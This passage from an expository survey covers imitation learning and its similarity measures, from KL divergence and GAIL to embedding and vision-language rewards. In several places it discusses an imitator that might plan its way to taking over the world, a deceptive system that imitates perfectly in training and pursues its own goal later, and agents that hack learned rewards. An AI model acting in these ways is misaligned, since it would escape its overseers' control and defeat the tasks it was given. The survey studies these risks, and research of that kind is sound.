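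The copycat is supposed to be safe because it never does anything the person wouldn't do. That requires a small reverse KL, which rules out actions the person never takes. But Cohen and colleagues point out that imitation training normally makes only forward KL reliably small. The difference is harmless when quality is scored between 0 and 1, as the log loss guarantee assumes, but not when a single error can do unlimited damage.

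Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised imitator that considers every computable model of how a person acts, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates on the evidence. For any model that fits the data, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts something quite different. If the second model's program is Δ bits longer, it starts with at least 2^−Δ times as much weight as the first. Data can't change this ratio before the event occurs, because both models make the same predictions until then. The imitator therefore can't rule out the behaviour the second model predicts, however long it has watched the person.

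New kinds of event keep occurring, too. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows extraordinarily slowly over time. Their example is self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous data sets. A possible remedy is an imitator that asks the person it imitates for help when it is uncertain. The theory is promising, but the ideal version takes too much computation to run, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it.

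### The dispute over advanced imitators

Researchers disagree about whether these remaining errors are dangerous. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues briefly that they might be. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible system trained to copy those decisions and biased toward simple explanations should learn something close to the planning process. But it probably won't learn the process exactly, and a slightly wrong planner could pursue goals its designers don't want. For example, the person may plan only a limited time ahead, while the imitator learns to plan with no limit.

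Krueger says he is very uncertain how much this matters. He also lists some replies to his own argument: mistakes in copying may be relatively harmless, and designers might be able to restrict the system to models that don't plan.

In the comments on Krueger's post, Jessica Taylor considered a person who could seize control of the laboratory by force but never does. She argued that if the imitator seized control, even a fairly simple classifier could tell it from the person, so an imitator that no classifier can tell apart won't do it. She acknowledged that someone would have to show that the classifier still works in new situations, and that a subtler plan might be detectable only from the imitator's internal states. Krueger replied that he didn't think indistinguishable imitation was realistic, and that he was talking about systems people might build in the coming decades.

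Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that Christiano by then planned to have the system imitate only a small part of human behaviour, which it could hopefully learn exactly. This would avoid the difficulty for that part, but Dai added that the same kind of problem would return when designers train further systems on the results.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced imitator of humans is very unlikely to take control of humanity and then allow human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that did both would be an extremely poor copy, whereas an advanced imitator is likely to copy people well.

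Cohen and Hutter restate Krueger's argument as a claim about simplicity. "Accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator might adopt the simpler one, and accomplishing something optimally typically involves taking control of everything that could interfere. They reply that no human has ever behaved this way. People may agonise for hours over the wording of a paper, but they don't take over the world to make sure the paper is good. Records of human behaviour are therefore strong evidence against the simpler idea.

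They also consider a case in which every recorded action of one kind is optimal. The imitator would then need a model in which people act like people in most situations and like perfect planners in a few, which is more complicated than a single model of human behaviour. If a small change would turn a wrong explanation into the correct one, they expect an advanced learning algorithm to make that change.

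Both sides accept that the copy will be inexact, but they expect different kinds of error. Krueger's argument requires only a small mistake in the planning process. Cohen and Hutter's imitator can get a person's jokes, spelling and arithmetic wrong, as long as it doesn't make the very conspicuous mistake of taking over the world. Their argument is strong if errors are independent. An imitator that makes a mistake once in a thousand steps would then have a one in 10³⁰ chance of making one on each of ten given steps in a row, and taking over the world would presumably require many more than ten. But a wrong planning process would push every step in the same direction, so the errors would not be independent.

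The records are also less informative about this mistake than Cohen and Hutter suggest. No human has taken total control, but none has had a realistic chance to. The data show many people declining to go to extremes for a better paper, which is good evidence against unlimited planning in ordinary life, but not direct evidence of what people would do with abilities that nobody has had. Cohen and Hutter's point that few people would accept extinction is more convincing because it depends on what people want as well as what they have been able to do.

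Cohen and Hutter answer five other arguments, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking over the whole. One, adapted from Hubinger and colleagues (2019), would defeat every similarity measure. A system with its own goal might imitate perfectly during training and pursue the goal later. It would get a perfect score on any measure applied to the training data, so training wouldn't change it. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a system needs one part that predicts the person and another that decides whether to go along with the prediction. They argue that because the second part always agrees during training, it does nothing useful, so training should put its parameters to better use and gradually remove the goal. They accept that this isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

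On the evidence so far, Cohen and Hutter have the stronger argument about systems that only imitate. If the strange twin in the idealised imitator needs a program 100 bits longer, for instance, the imitator might give it a probability of about one in 10³⁰, which is negligible if the system just acts on its predictions. But that small probability matters when designers use the imitator to restrain an agent that maximises a reward, usually by penalising the agent's reverse KL from the imitator.

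Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent can wait for an unprecedented event and then do almost anything that earns a high reward, at a total penalty of roughly those 100 bits, however long it continues. The human demonstrator might never behave that way, but the penalty compares the agent with the imitator, not the human. Total variation would be a worse measure than KL. With a limit of 0.01, for example, the agent could do something disastrous in one run out of a hundred, even if the imitator were a perfect copy of a person who would never do it.

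## From 2016: letting a trained classifier judge the resemblance

In the game that Christiano proposed, a machine learns by fooling a classifier that guesses whether a human or the machine made each attempt. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) also trains a policy to fool a classifier, but it works from recordings, so the human can't adjust their behavior to make it easier to imitate. Ho and Ermon introduced GAIL in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) to avoid the drawbacks of two older approaches. Cloning needs a lot of data because small errors compound. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by comparing whole runs, but many versions must solve a full reinforcement-learning problem each time they adjust the reward.

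Ho and Ermon also wanted to avoid a hand-picked list of features like Abbeel and Ng's, because an imitator can do well on every listed feature and still behave differently. GAIL replaces the list with a neural network that can, in principle, detect any difference, so it seems that nobody has to decide which differences count.

### How GAIL works

GAIL compares how often the demonstrator and the imitator produce each pair of a situation and an action. Let q(x) be the share of the demonstrator's steps that consist of the pair x, and p(x) the imitator's share. The discriminator D looks at a pair and gives the probability that it came from the demonstrator. The policy π and the discriminator then pull the following quantity in opposite directions, with D trying to raise it and π trying to lower it:

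E_q[log D(x)] + E_p[log(1 − D(x))] − λH(π)

E_q and E_p are averages over the demonstrator's pairs and the imitator's. H(π) is the entropy of the policy's actions, and λ is a weight that Ho and Ermon set to zero in all but one of their tasks. (They label the two sides the other way round, which makes no difference to the result.) Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the imitator and collect its pairs.
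2. Adjust the discriminator to separate these from the demonstrator's pairs.
3. Change the policy slightly by reinforcement learning, with −log(1 − D(x)) as the reward for each step.

If the policy stays fixed, it is easy to work out the best discriminator. Each pair contributes q log D + p log(1 − D) to the total, and the derivative with respect to D is q/D − p/(1 − D). This is zero when

D = q/(q + p)

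So if the demonstrator produces a pair three times as often as the imitator, the best answer is 0.75. Putting this D back into the first two terms gives

Σ q log[q/(q + p)] + Σ p log[p/(q + p)] = 2 JS(q, p) − log 4

because q + p is twice the even mixture that defines the Jensen-Shannon divergence, JS. The policy can't change log 4, so the only way to lower the score of the best discriminator is to lower the Jensen-Shannon divergence. At the minimum, p equals q and the discriminator can do no better than give every pair a probability of one half.

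Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk. The demonstrators were policies they had trained on each task's true reward, which the imitators never saw. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On the humanoid, it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never passed 60%. Feature matching did worse than random actions on a four-legged robot. But cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on a simple reaching task. GAIL also needs a lot of practice, about as much as it took to train the demonstrators from the true reward.

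GAIL has no list of features, but it still has a similarity measure, which Ho and Ermon say they chose. They prove that inverse reinforcement learning with a penalty on the learned reward always minimises some gap between q and p, and that the penalty determines which gap. Without a penalty, the imitator has to match every frequency in the recordings exactly. Most pairs never occur in a finite set of recordings, so it would have to avoid all the pairs that are missing, even harmless ones. Ho and Ermon picked a penalty that produces the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and they explain in an appendix how to produce other f-divergences.

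### One discriminator, three measures

A designer can switch to another divergence by changing one line of code. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a later method by Justin Fu and colleagues, trains the same kind of discriminator but pays the policy log D − log(1 − D) for each step. With the best discriminator this equals log(q/p), and its average over the imitator's own behaviour is

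Σ p log(q/p) = −KL(p‖q)

A policy that maximises this reward therefore minimises reverse KL. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) point this out in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* and add a forward-KL version called FAIRL. Its reward is −(q/p) log(q/p), which averages to −KL(q‖p). The table shows the reward each method gives for a step, depending on whether the expert or the policy produces that pair more often.

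| Method | Measure it minimises | Demonstrator 10 times as often | Equally often | Imitator 10 times as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Jensen-Shannon | 2.40 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| AIRL | reverse KL | 2.30 | 0 | −2.30 |
| FAIRL | forward KL | −23.0 | 0 | 0.23 |

AIRL's rewards are the easiest to understand, since they send the imitator where the demonstrator goes more often and away from where the demonstrator goes less often. FAIRL's rewards seem backwards because they heavily penalize the imitator for visiting places it has neglected. Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret this as making the imitator spread out at first and then close in on what the demonstrator does most.

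Whether the reward is positive or negative can also matter. GAIL's reward in the table is never negative, so if an attempt can end early, the imitator gains by keeping it going. Ghasemipour and colleagues instead write GAIL's reward as log D, which is never positive, so the imitator gains by ending the attempt quickly. This could matter for a walking robot whose attempt ends when it falls over.

Cloning minimises forward KL too, but it compares only actions, and only in situations the demonstrator met. FAIRL and the other adversarial methods also compare how often the imitator and the demonstrator reach each situation. Ke and colleagues also connect DAgger, in which the demonstrator labels situations the imitator reaches, with total variation.

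### Does Jensen-Shannon cover or seek?

Researchers disagree about whether Jensen-Shannon divergence, which lies between forward and reverse KL, is mode-covering like forward KL or mode-seeking like reverse KL. In 2019, Ke and colleagues first described it as mode-covering, but later in the same paper they say it can be either. Also in 2019, Ghasemipour and colleagues put GAIL, which uses Jensen-Shannon, with AIRL among the methods that lean towards mode-seeking.

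Ke and colleagues drew their evidence from two problems small enough for them to check every available policy. In one, the demonstrator chooses each of two good actions half the time and never chooses a third, bad one. The imitator can always take one good action, always take the other, or follow a mixture that sometimes includes the bad action. Minimizing reverse KL led the imitator to a single good action, while minimizing forward KL or Jensen-Shannon led it to the mixture. The results were similar on a grid of nine squares with an undesirable square in the middle. But they also found that the policy selected depends on how often the mixture errs.

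In a driving version of the first problem, demonstrators pass a tree on the left half the time and on the right half the time. One imitator always goes left. The other imitators use both sides equally but sometimes hit the tree.

| Imitator | Forward KL | Jensen-Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | infinite | 0.216 | 0.69 |
| Uses both sides, crashes 10% of the time | 0.11 | 0.036 | infinite |
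| Uses both sides, crashes 50% of the time | 0.69 | 0.216 | infinite |
| Uses both sides, crashes 60% of the time | 0.92 | 0.274 | infinite |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is lower for covering both sides than for keeping to the single safe side when the crash rate is below 50%, and higher when the crash rate is above 50%. At exactly 50% the two tie.

The tie follows from the symmetry of the measure. Suppose one imitator leaves out something that makes up a share r of the demonstrator's behaviour and is otherwise faithful. Another covers everything in the right proportions, but in a share c of its attempts it does something the demonstrator never does. Swapping imitator and demonstrator turns the first error into the second, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same either way. The divergence is therefore lower for the first imitator exactly when c is greater than r.

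So both descriptions are right, but for different demonstrations. If only one driver in a hundred passes on the right, we would expect an imitator trained with Jensen-Shannon divergence to stop passing on the right rather than crash 2% of the time. If half of them do, we would expect it to accept a crash rate of up to 50% to keep passing on both sides. There is no obvious reason why the acceptable crash rate should depend on how many drivers pass on the right.

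### How much does the direction matter in practice?

Tests on larger problems give less support to the idea that the divergence matters. Ke and colleagues compared reverse KL with GAIL on six simulated robots. Reverse KL ended with a higher reward on three, and the two methods did about equally well on the other three. But both methods kept getting stuck, so the researchers mixed some of the true reward into the training signal. The demonstrators were also trained policies with only one way of moving, so the tests did not cover the two-sided case.

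Ghasemipour and colleagues set out to discover why adversarial methods beat cloning. They suspected either that it helps to compare situations as well as actions, or that it helps to seek modes. FAIRL separates the two explanations, because it compares situations but uses the same direction of KL as cloning. They trained imitators on 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations, keeping only every twentieth step. These are the average scores with four demonstrations:

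| Simulated robot | Cloning | AIRL (reverse KL) | FAIRL (forward KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −62 | 8,043 | 7,924 |
| Ant | 82 | 6,024 | 6,607 |
| Walker | 1,804 | 3,979 | 4,297 |
| Hopper | 1,435 | 3,393 | 3,379 |

The two adversarial methods score about the same and far above cloning, so most of the advantage comes from comparing situations. Cloning may do unusually badly here, since Spencer and colleagues got good scores from it on similar robots with 25 demonstrations. Ghasemipour and colleagues add that either AIRL or FAIRL can beat the other with enough tuning. They also say that a proper test of the direction of KL would need demonstrators who do the task in several ways.

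This supports the engineer who thinks the choice of measure is mostly harmless, at least when there is one good way to do a task and the imitator can nearly reproduce it. But whether to compare situations as well as actions is also a choice of similarity measure, and it made an enormous difference.

Designers can even leave actions out of the comparison. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained a simulated arm to push an object by matching the positions of the arm's tip to lines and points they had drawn in space with a short script. They needed no demonstrations, and the target didn't have to be achievable. They warn that two different policies can visit the same situations equally often, so a perfect match doesn't guarantee the same behaviour.

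### Learning the divergence

When it is unclear which divergence to use, it may be possible to learn one from the data. *f-GAIL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) adds a third network to represent the divergence. Every f-divergence corresponds to a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and the network always produces a function that meets the equivalent conditions. Training adjusts this network and the discriminator together to make the gap between demonstrator and imitator as large as possible, while adjusting the policy to close it.

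The method did well in six simulated tasks. With four demonstrations of a two-legged walking robot, f-GAIL scored 4,448, compared with 3,577 for a reverse-KL method, 2,728 for GAIL, 1,327 for AIRL and 848 for cloning. The demonstrator scored 5,657. The detailed results include a few exceptions to Zhang and colleagues' claim that f-GAIL beat every alternative in all the tasks. For example, cloning scored slightly higher on Hopper with four demonstrations, as did AIRL on HalfCheetah with 25. f-GAIL also learned similar divergences for similar tasks, such as controlling the hopping and walking robots.

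f-GAIL selects the divergence that makes the imitator look as different from the demonstrator as possible. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a divergence measures the discrepancy more precisely and leaves more room for improvement. But multiplying any f-divergence by ten gives another f-divergence, ten times as large, so there is no largest one. The size of the divergence network, its starting values and the length of training limit the search, and these settings affect the result. On the reaching task, where scores closer to zero are better, f-GAIL scored −22.8 when the network had one layer, −10.6 with four and −15.8 with seven.

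A large difference also isn't necessarily an important one. Forward KL is infinite for the driver who always goes left, and reverse KL is infinite for the driver who uses both sides and sometimes hits the tree. A search for the largest divergence can therefore give both drivers an infinite penalty, which is no reason to prefer the one who never crashes. Zhang and colleagues used the true reward of each task to show that f-GAIL works, but the search itself doesn't use that reward. The search also covers only f-divergences, and they leave the Wasserstein distance to future work.

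### What the discriminator can see

The result that GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence assumes a discriminator with unlimited capacity, as *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) notes. A real discriminator is a network of limited size, trained on a limited number of recordings. Ke and colleagues point out that its score can only underestimate the true divergence, because differences the network can't represent don't count. The network therefore works rather like a list of features to compare, except that the list is hard to read and wasn't written by a person.

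The designer also chooses the discriminator's inputs. In GAIL, these are a situation and an action. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018), they are two successive situations, so the discriminator can judge what changed but not which action caused the change. This resembles the Hertfordshire group's choice between effect and action measures. Using successive situations lets a robot learn from a demonstrator whose actions are unknown, but the comparison may miss the action when it matters, as with a surgeon's grip.

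Giving the discriminator more information is also risky, as *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) explains. Early in training, the discriminator can easily recognise the imitator by its clumsiness. As the imitator improves, that difference disappears, and the discriminator has to find something else that separates the two sets of images, such as the lighting. The reward then depends more and more on features that are irrelevant to the task and that the imitator often can't control.

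They tested this with simulated robot arms that learned largely from camera images. For each task, a person recorded 100 demonstrations by operating the arm remotely. An imitator earned one point for each step in which the task was complete, up to 200. The comparison method was an improved version of GAIL that ended an attempt early if the imitator was doing well. This kept success rare in the imitator's data, so that the discriminator would continue to associate success with the demonstrator.

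This version of GAIL scored about 165 at lifting a red block. Its score fell to about 30 when Żołna and colleagues added a blue block and a green block that the robot could ignore. The discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations, which let it recognise them perfectly. The imitator started from other positions, so nothing it did could make its attempts look like the demonstrator's.

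Two further tests support this explanation. In one, the researchers started the imitator's training attempts from the recorded block positions, so the discriminator could no longer use the positions to tell the imitator from the humans, and GAIL did much better. In the other, they gave the discriminator 25 new human demonstrations, and it classified them as the imitator's work because it had learned to recognise the original recordings rather than the skill they were supposed to show.

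### Who decides what is irrelevant

Żołna and colleagues' remedy, TRAIL, adds a second set of images from both the demonstrator and the imitator that should differ only in irrelevant ways. The discriminator must not be able to tell whose images are whose. Whenever it classifies at least half of them correctly, training reverses the discriminator's objective on those images, so that it unlearns the differences it was using. In most of the experiments, the set consisted of the first ten frames of each attempt, before the arm had done much. With TRAIL, the imitator scored about 155 with the red block alone and about 180 with the extra blocks.

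With TRAIL, nobody has to list the misleading features, such as the blue block or the lighting, but somebody has to choose the images. Żołna and colleagues write in their conclusion that TRAIL needs no knowledge of the misleading features because it neutralises them automatically. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they say that they don't try to automate the choice of images and that TRAIL helps when the designer has some prior knowledge of what is irrelevant.

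Using the first ten frames assumes that nothing in the first second or so matters, which is reasonable for lifting a block. But if the demonstrators always waited until nobody was within reach of the arm, an empty workspace would distinguish their first frames from the imitator's, and TRAIL would train the discriminator to ignore that difference. The imitator would lose a reward for keeping clear of people, even though the demonstrations contained evidence for it. Żołna and colleagues found that using up to 20 frames worked well and that results gradually got worse beyond that.

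The designers also chose which differences count when they distorted the training images. They randomly changed brightness, contrast and colour saturation, cropped and rotated the pictures and added noise, so that the discriminator couldn't rely on such details. Without these distortions, TRAIL scored about 10 instead of about 180 when the extra blocks were present. But a robot that had to sort ripe fruit from unripe might need some of the colour information.

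Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, try to use variety in the data to identify the relevant features. They compare the problem to a classifier that tells cows from camels by the background. A camera operator who followed its scores might end up filming scenery with no animal in it. Cows and camels differ in the same ways wherever they are, even when the background changes. Likewise, a feature that separates demonstrator from imitator in every setting is more likely to be relevant.

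To find such features, the method adds a penalty to the discriminator's training. The penalty measures whether making the discriminator's output slightly more or less confident would reduce its errors in each setting. If the output relies on a feature that is informative in one setting and misleading in another, no single level of confidence suits both, and the penalty grows. The method needs data from varied settings, which can come from different demonstrators or from the imitator's own attempts at different stages of training.

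With ten demonstrations and a learning algorithm that reuses old attempts, the penalty raised GAIL's average score on the Ant robot from 2,163 to 4,291, and AIRL's score on the walking robot from 2,356 to 4,213. However, the scores varied widely between runs. The researchers report a consistent benefit in a simple navigation task, but their figures are mixed, and in one setting plain GAIL did better than every version with the penalty.

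Like the weights derived from steady habits in the cup example, this approach can treat a shared but pointless habit as relevant. It can also treat a relevant habit, such as slowing down near people, as an accident of the setting if only the careful demonstrators do it.

### Two cases from 2026

In the Wasserstein version of adversarial imitation, the hidden choice is the ground cost. The distance can be computed with a discriminator f that gives each situation a score:

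W(q, p) = max {E_q[f(x)] − E_p[f(x)]}

The maximum runs over every f whose scores for two situations never differ by more than the ground cost d between them. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* that the usual way to enforce this limit, penalising the slope of f, makes d the straight-line distance between the raw numbers that describe the two situations. A designer who never thought about a ground cost therefore counts a difference of one metre the same as a difference of one radian, as in the first cup calculation.

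Straight-line distance can mislead even when the units are sensible. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the agent is close to a state the demonstrator visited but can't reach it, as when a wall separates two points in a maze. A more distant state with a clear route would be better. Their method learns which states lead to which others from an untrained agent's random movements, and gives each state an embedding that reflects this. The ground cost is then the distance between embeddings. They report that an imitator can then match the demonstrator's performance on several simulated robots from as little as one recording, without seeing any actions.

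Reachability is a sensible basis for comparing positions in a maze, but using it still means someone has chosen which differences matter more. A distance between embeddings is also the same in both directions. A full cup can be spilled in a moment but the spill can't be undone, so a single distance between the two states must be wrong for one direction.

In the other case, the discriminator had picked up a sensible feature. Klask is a table game in which each player uses a magnet under the board to move a peg and knock a ball into the opponent's goal. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, trained GAIL to play a simplified version in simulation and then examined its discriminator. They took recorded moments of play and changed only the distance between the peg and the ball. The discriminator's score fell steadily as the distance grew, so it had learned that the demonstrator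 stays near the ball. The demonstrator's designers had written a reward for the same behavior by hand.

But the imitator tended to sit passively in the middle. Against a copy of itself, 20% of rounds ended with a player's peg in a goal, which is a fault, compared with about 16% for a cloned policy. Sohm and colleagues suggest that the reward may have been too weak to follow, because moving the peg from far away to beside the ball raised the discriminator's probability only from 0.50 to 0.52. A classifier can rank behaviours correctly but score them so similarly that the agent has little reason to prefer one to another.

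Sohm and colleagues caution that they can't be sure of the cause. The demonstrator's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, but the imitator could go up to 1.0, and the trained policy commanded that maximum on 99.65% of steps. The discriminator could have told the two apart by speed alone, but it was right only 55 to 60% of the time during training, perhaps partly because they stopped updating it whenever it got too good at spotting the imitator. Its average loss was about 0.68, which corresponds to an estimated Jensen-Shannon divergence of roughly 0.01. If the imitator was already moving at full speed by then, the true divergence was close to the maximum of 0.69.

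## From 2018: measuring resemblance in a learned embedding

Most of the imitators described so far learned from joint angles, steering commands or other numbers that a robot or simulator records. Learning from videos of people would be much cheaper, but a video records no actions, shows a different body from the robot's, and often has a different camera angle. Comparing videos pixel by pixel doesn't work, because moving the camera a few centimetres changes nearly every pixel, while filling a cup changes only the few pixels inside its rim. A pixel measure would therefore rate a full cup as more similar to an empty one filmed from the same spot than to the same full cup filmed from the side.

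Researchers therefore compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that a trained network, here called the encoder, produces from the images. The reward is usually some version of

r = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

where o is the current image from the robot's camera, g is the target and φ is the encoder. The target can be a frame of a demonstration, a picture of the finished task or, with a second encoder that maps text into the same space, a sentence. The designer no longer has to list features or choose units. But someone has to train the encoder, and that requires a rule about which images should end up close together and which far apart.

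### Same moment, different camera

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, a method published in final form in 2018, took their rule from time. They filmed people pouring drinks with two phones at once. Each training example has three frames: an anchor, the other phone's frame from the same moment, and a frame from a different moment of the same recording. Training adjusts the encoder f until

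‖f(anchor) − f(same moment)‖² + α < ‖f(anchor) − f(other moment)‖²

where α is a fixed margin. Anything that differs between the two cameras, such as viewpoint, lighting or background, therefore counts as no difference. Anything that changes from one moment to the next counts, even if it changes only a few pixels, as a rising level of liquid does.

All three frames come from the same recording, so the rule doesn't require the encoder to distinguish cups in different recordings. Sermanet and colleagues found that different objects at the same stage of pouring were close together in the embedding, which helps a robot pour from a cup it hasn't seen before. This closeness would be a drawback if the demonstrator had picked one cup because the other contained bleach.

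They trained the encoder on about an hour of video: 20 minutes of people pouring, 20 minutes of people handling cups and bottles in other ways, and 20 minutes of robot arms with cups. A robot arm then had to learn to pour beads from a single video of a person pouring a liquid. At each step, the reward compared the robot's current image with the frame at the same point in the video. After ten rounds of ten attempts, the robot poured consistently. It failed with an encoder trained to classify photographs and with one trained on the same videos without pairing the cameras.

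The embedding was much more reliable about the hand than about the result. When the researchers matched each frame with its nearest neighbour in another video, the two frames disagreed about whether a hand was touching the container 7.8% of the time, and about whether the receiving cup held any liquid 31.5% of the time. Random matching gets each wrong about half the time.

The learned embedding could also replace the table of matching joints that the Hertfordshire group wrote by hand for each pair of bodies. A robot learned to predict its own joint angles from embedded images of itself, and the same predictor worked on images of people. When a person crouched, the robot lowered its torso, although nobody had specified that these movements correspond.

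### Distance as time left

A later method treats images as similar if people get from one to the other quickly. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, trained an encoder called VIP on part of Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks. They treat the last frame of each clip as its goal. The training objective pulls the first frame towards the goal, but it also pushes each frame to be about one step further from the goal than the next one, so a frame's distance from the goal reflects the time remaining. For example, if each later step counts 2% less than the one before, a frame ten steps from the end should be about 9 units away and a frame fifty steps from the end about 32.

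To use VIP, a designer supplies a picture of the finished task, and the robot earns a reward whenever its view gets closer to that picture. Like the reachability embedding described earlier, VIP can treat a full cup and a spilled one as similar.

Ma and colleagues tested the reward on 12 tasks in a simulated kitchen, with three camera positions for each. A planner tried sequences of actions and favoured those with the highest reward. When it could try more sequences, its success rate with VIP rose to 44%. With the other embeddings, more searching often made the results worse. This is reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward without doing the task. A more thorough search is better at finding images that the encoder wrongly places close to the goal.

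They also used the reward to improve behavioural cloning on a real robot, with about 20 demonstrations per task. They multiplied the loss at each recorded step by exp(τR), where R is the step's reward and τ is a constant, so that steps that visibly advanced the task counted for more. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Plain cloning with VIP | Weighted by VIP reward | Weighted by the reward of an earlier embedding (R3M) |
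|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| Push a bottle | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Place a melon | 10% | 60% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 20% | 90% | 0% |

R3M learned from the same videos with a different objective, so the last two columns suggest that the choice of what to pull together and push apart in the embedding can decide whether a robot learns to fold a towel at all. However, ten trials per task is a small sample.

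### Comparing an image with a sentence

A vision-language model is a network trained on images together with text. The best-known for rewards is CLIP, a pair of encoders that learned from captioned images to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. With CLIP, a designer can type an instruction and reward the agent when its view comes closer to the sentence, without recording a demonstration. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

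cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their magnitudes.

This measure can go wrong, for example, with a crude embedding that only counts words. Each word has its own dimension, and the measure compares a description of what the agent did with the instruction.

| Instruction | What the agent did | Cosine similarity | Done? |
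|---|---|---|---|
| take the red pill | take the blue pill | 0.75 | no |
| take the red pill | swallow the crimson tablet | 0.25 | yes |
| pick up a tool, then fix a machine | pick up a tool | 0.79 | no |
| turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance | perform maintenance, then turn off the machinery | 1.00 | no |

Trained encoders are far more sophisticated, but Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that these encoders make the same kinds of mistake. The instructions in the table come from their paper. They fine-tuned CLIP on expert play from three games: Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft; Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure; and a Minigrid task in which the agent has to visit objects in a set order. They then altered matching pairs of video and instruction so that they no longer matched, by reversing the video, negating the instruction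 ("do not..."), cutting off half of the video or instruction, or swapping the order of two steps. The altered pairs still got high similarity scores, even though the researchers had trained the model on similar pairs as examples of mismatches.

Next they trained agents on these rewards, with a list of instructions for each game. One reward model compared the instruction with the latest frame, and the other compared it with a stretch of play. For comparison, a third agent got extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and a fourth got only the game's own rare rewards. A higher score means the agent completed more of the subtasks consistently.

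| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| similarity, latest frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| similarity, stretch of play | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

On average, agents given the two similarity rewards did 49% and 41% worse than the agent that sought novelty. In every game, they also did worse than agents given no extra reward, though only barely in Montezuma's Revenge. In that game, agents collected reward all over the map, including for falling off cliffs. The Crafter results may exaggerate the problem, because Huang and colleagues found that the fixed list of instructions also hindered agents. For example, it included nothing that would help an agent under attack by zombies.

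They suspected that false positives (rewards for failure) do more harm than false negatives (missed rewards for success). To test this, they built a perfect reward from the game's internal data and made two damaged versions. One dropped some of the correct rewards, and the other added small one-off rewards where the agent had achieved nothing. The added rewards hurt learning more because they led the agent away from the goal, rather than just leaving it without help.

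A good score on test data didn't prevent this. In Crafter, 98% of the rewards that the model gave on held-out expert play were correct, yet agents trained on it still did badly. New agents succeed far less often than experts, so a larger share of their rewards is false. If a new agent fulfils an instruction in one attempt out of 10,000, and the model wrongly rewards 1% of the rest, the agent gets about 100 false rewards for every true one.

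Their remedy gives a single reward when the similarity passes a strict threshold, and reduces the reward for any instruction that triggers it too often. This raised the latest-frame model's Minigrid score from 12.4 to 37.5 and its Montezuma score from 0.142 to 0.162, but lowered its Crafter score from 9.4 to 8.0. The threshold also misses more successes. The researchers accept this because of their finding about false positives, but a strict threshold might be the wrong choice for a task in which success is so rare that the agent needs every reward.

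### Whole videos and the order of events

Rewarding closeness frame by frame, as time-contrastive networks do, forces the robot to keep the demonstrator's pace. If it pauses for a second, it is a second behind for the rest of the video and loses reward throughout. Many researchers have therefore turned to optimal transport, the calculation behind the Wasserstein distance, and applied it to all the frames of two videos at once. Each of the robot's T frames carries a weight of 1/T, and each of the demonstration's frames an equal share too. The ground cost is the distance between two frames' embeddings. The reward for frame t is

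R(t) = −Σⱼ d(oₜ, gⱼ) μ(t, j)

where gⱼ is frame j of the demonstration and μ(t, j) is the weight that the cheapest plan moves between the two frames.

But this reward ignores the order of the frames. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, show this with a grid on which the demonstrator moves clockwise. An agent that also moves clockwise earns the same reward as one that moves anticlockwise and visits the subgoals in reverse order.

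A smaller version needs only four squares, arranged two by two. Going clockwise, they contain a door, an off switch, a saw and an on switch. The demonstrator comes in at the door, switches the saw off, cleans it and switches it back on. The distance between two frames is the number of moves between the squares.

| Step | Demonstration | Correct run | Reversed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | door | door | door |
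| 2 | off switch | off switch | on switch |
| 3 | saw | saw | saw |
| 4 | on switch | on switch | off switch |

In the correct run, the optimal plan matches each frame with the demonstration's frame at the same step. In the reversed run, it matches step 2 with the demonstration's step 4, and step 4 with the demonstration's step 2. The distance between matched frames is zero in both runs, so both earn a total of 0, the highest reward possible, although the second robot cleans the saw while it is running. Shuffling the frames of a video never changes its total reward under this method.

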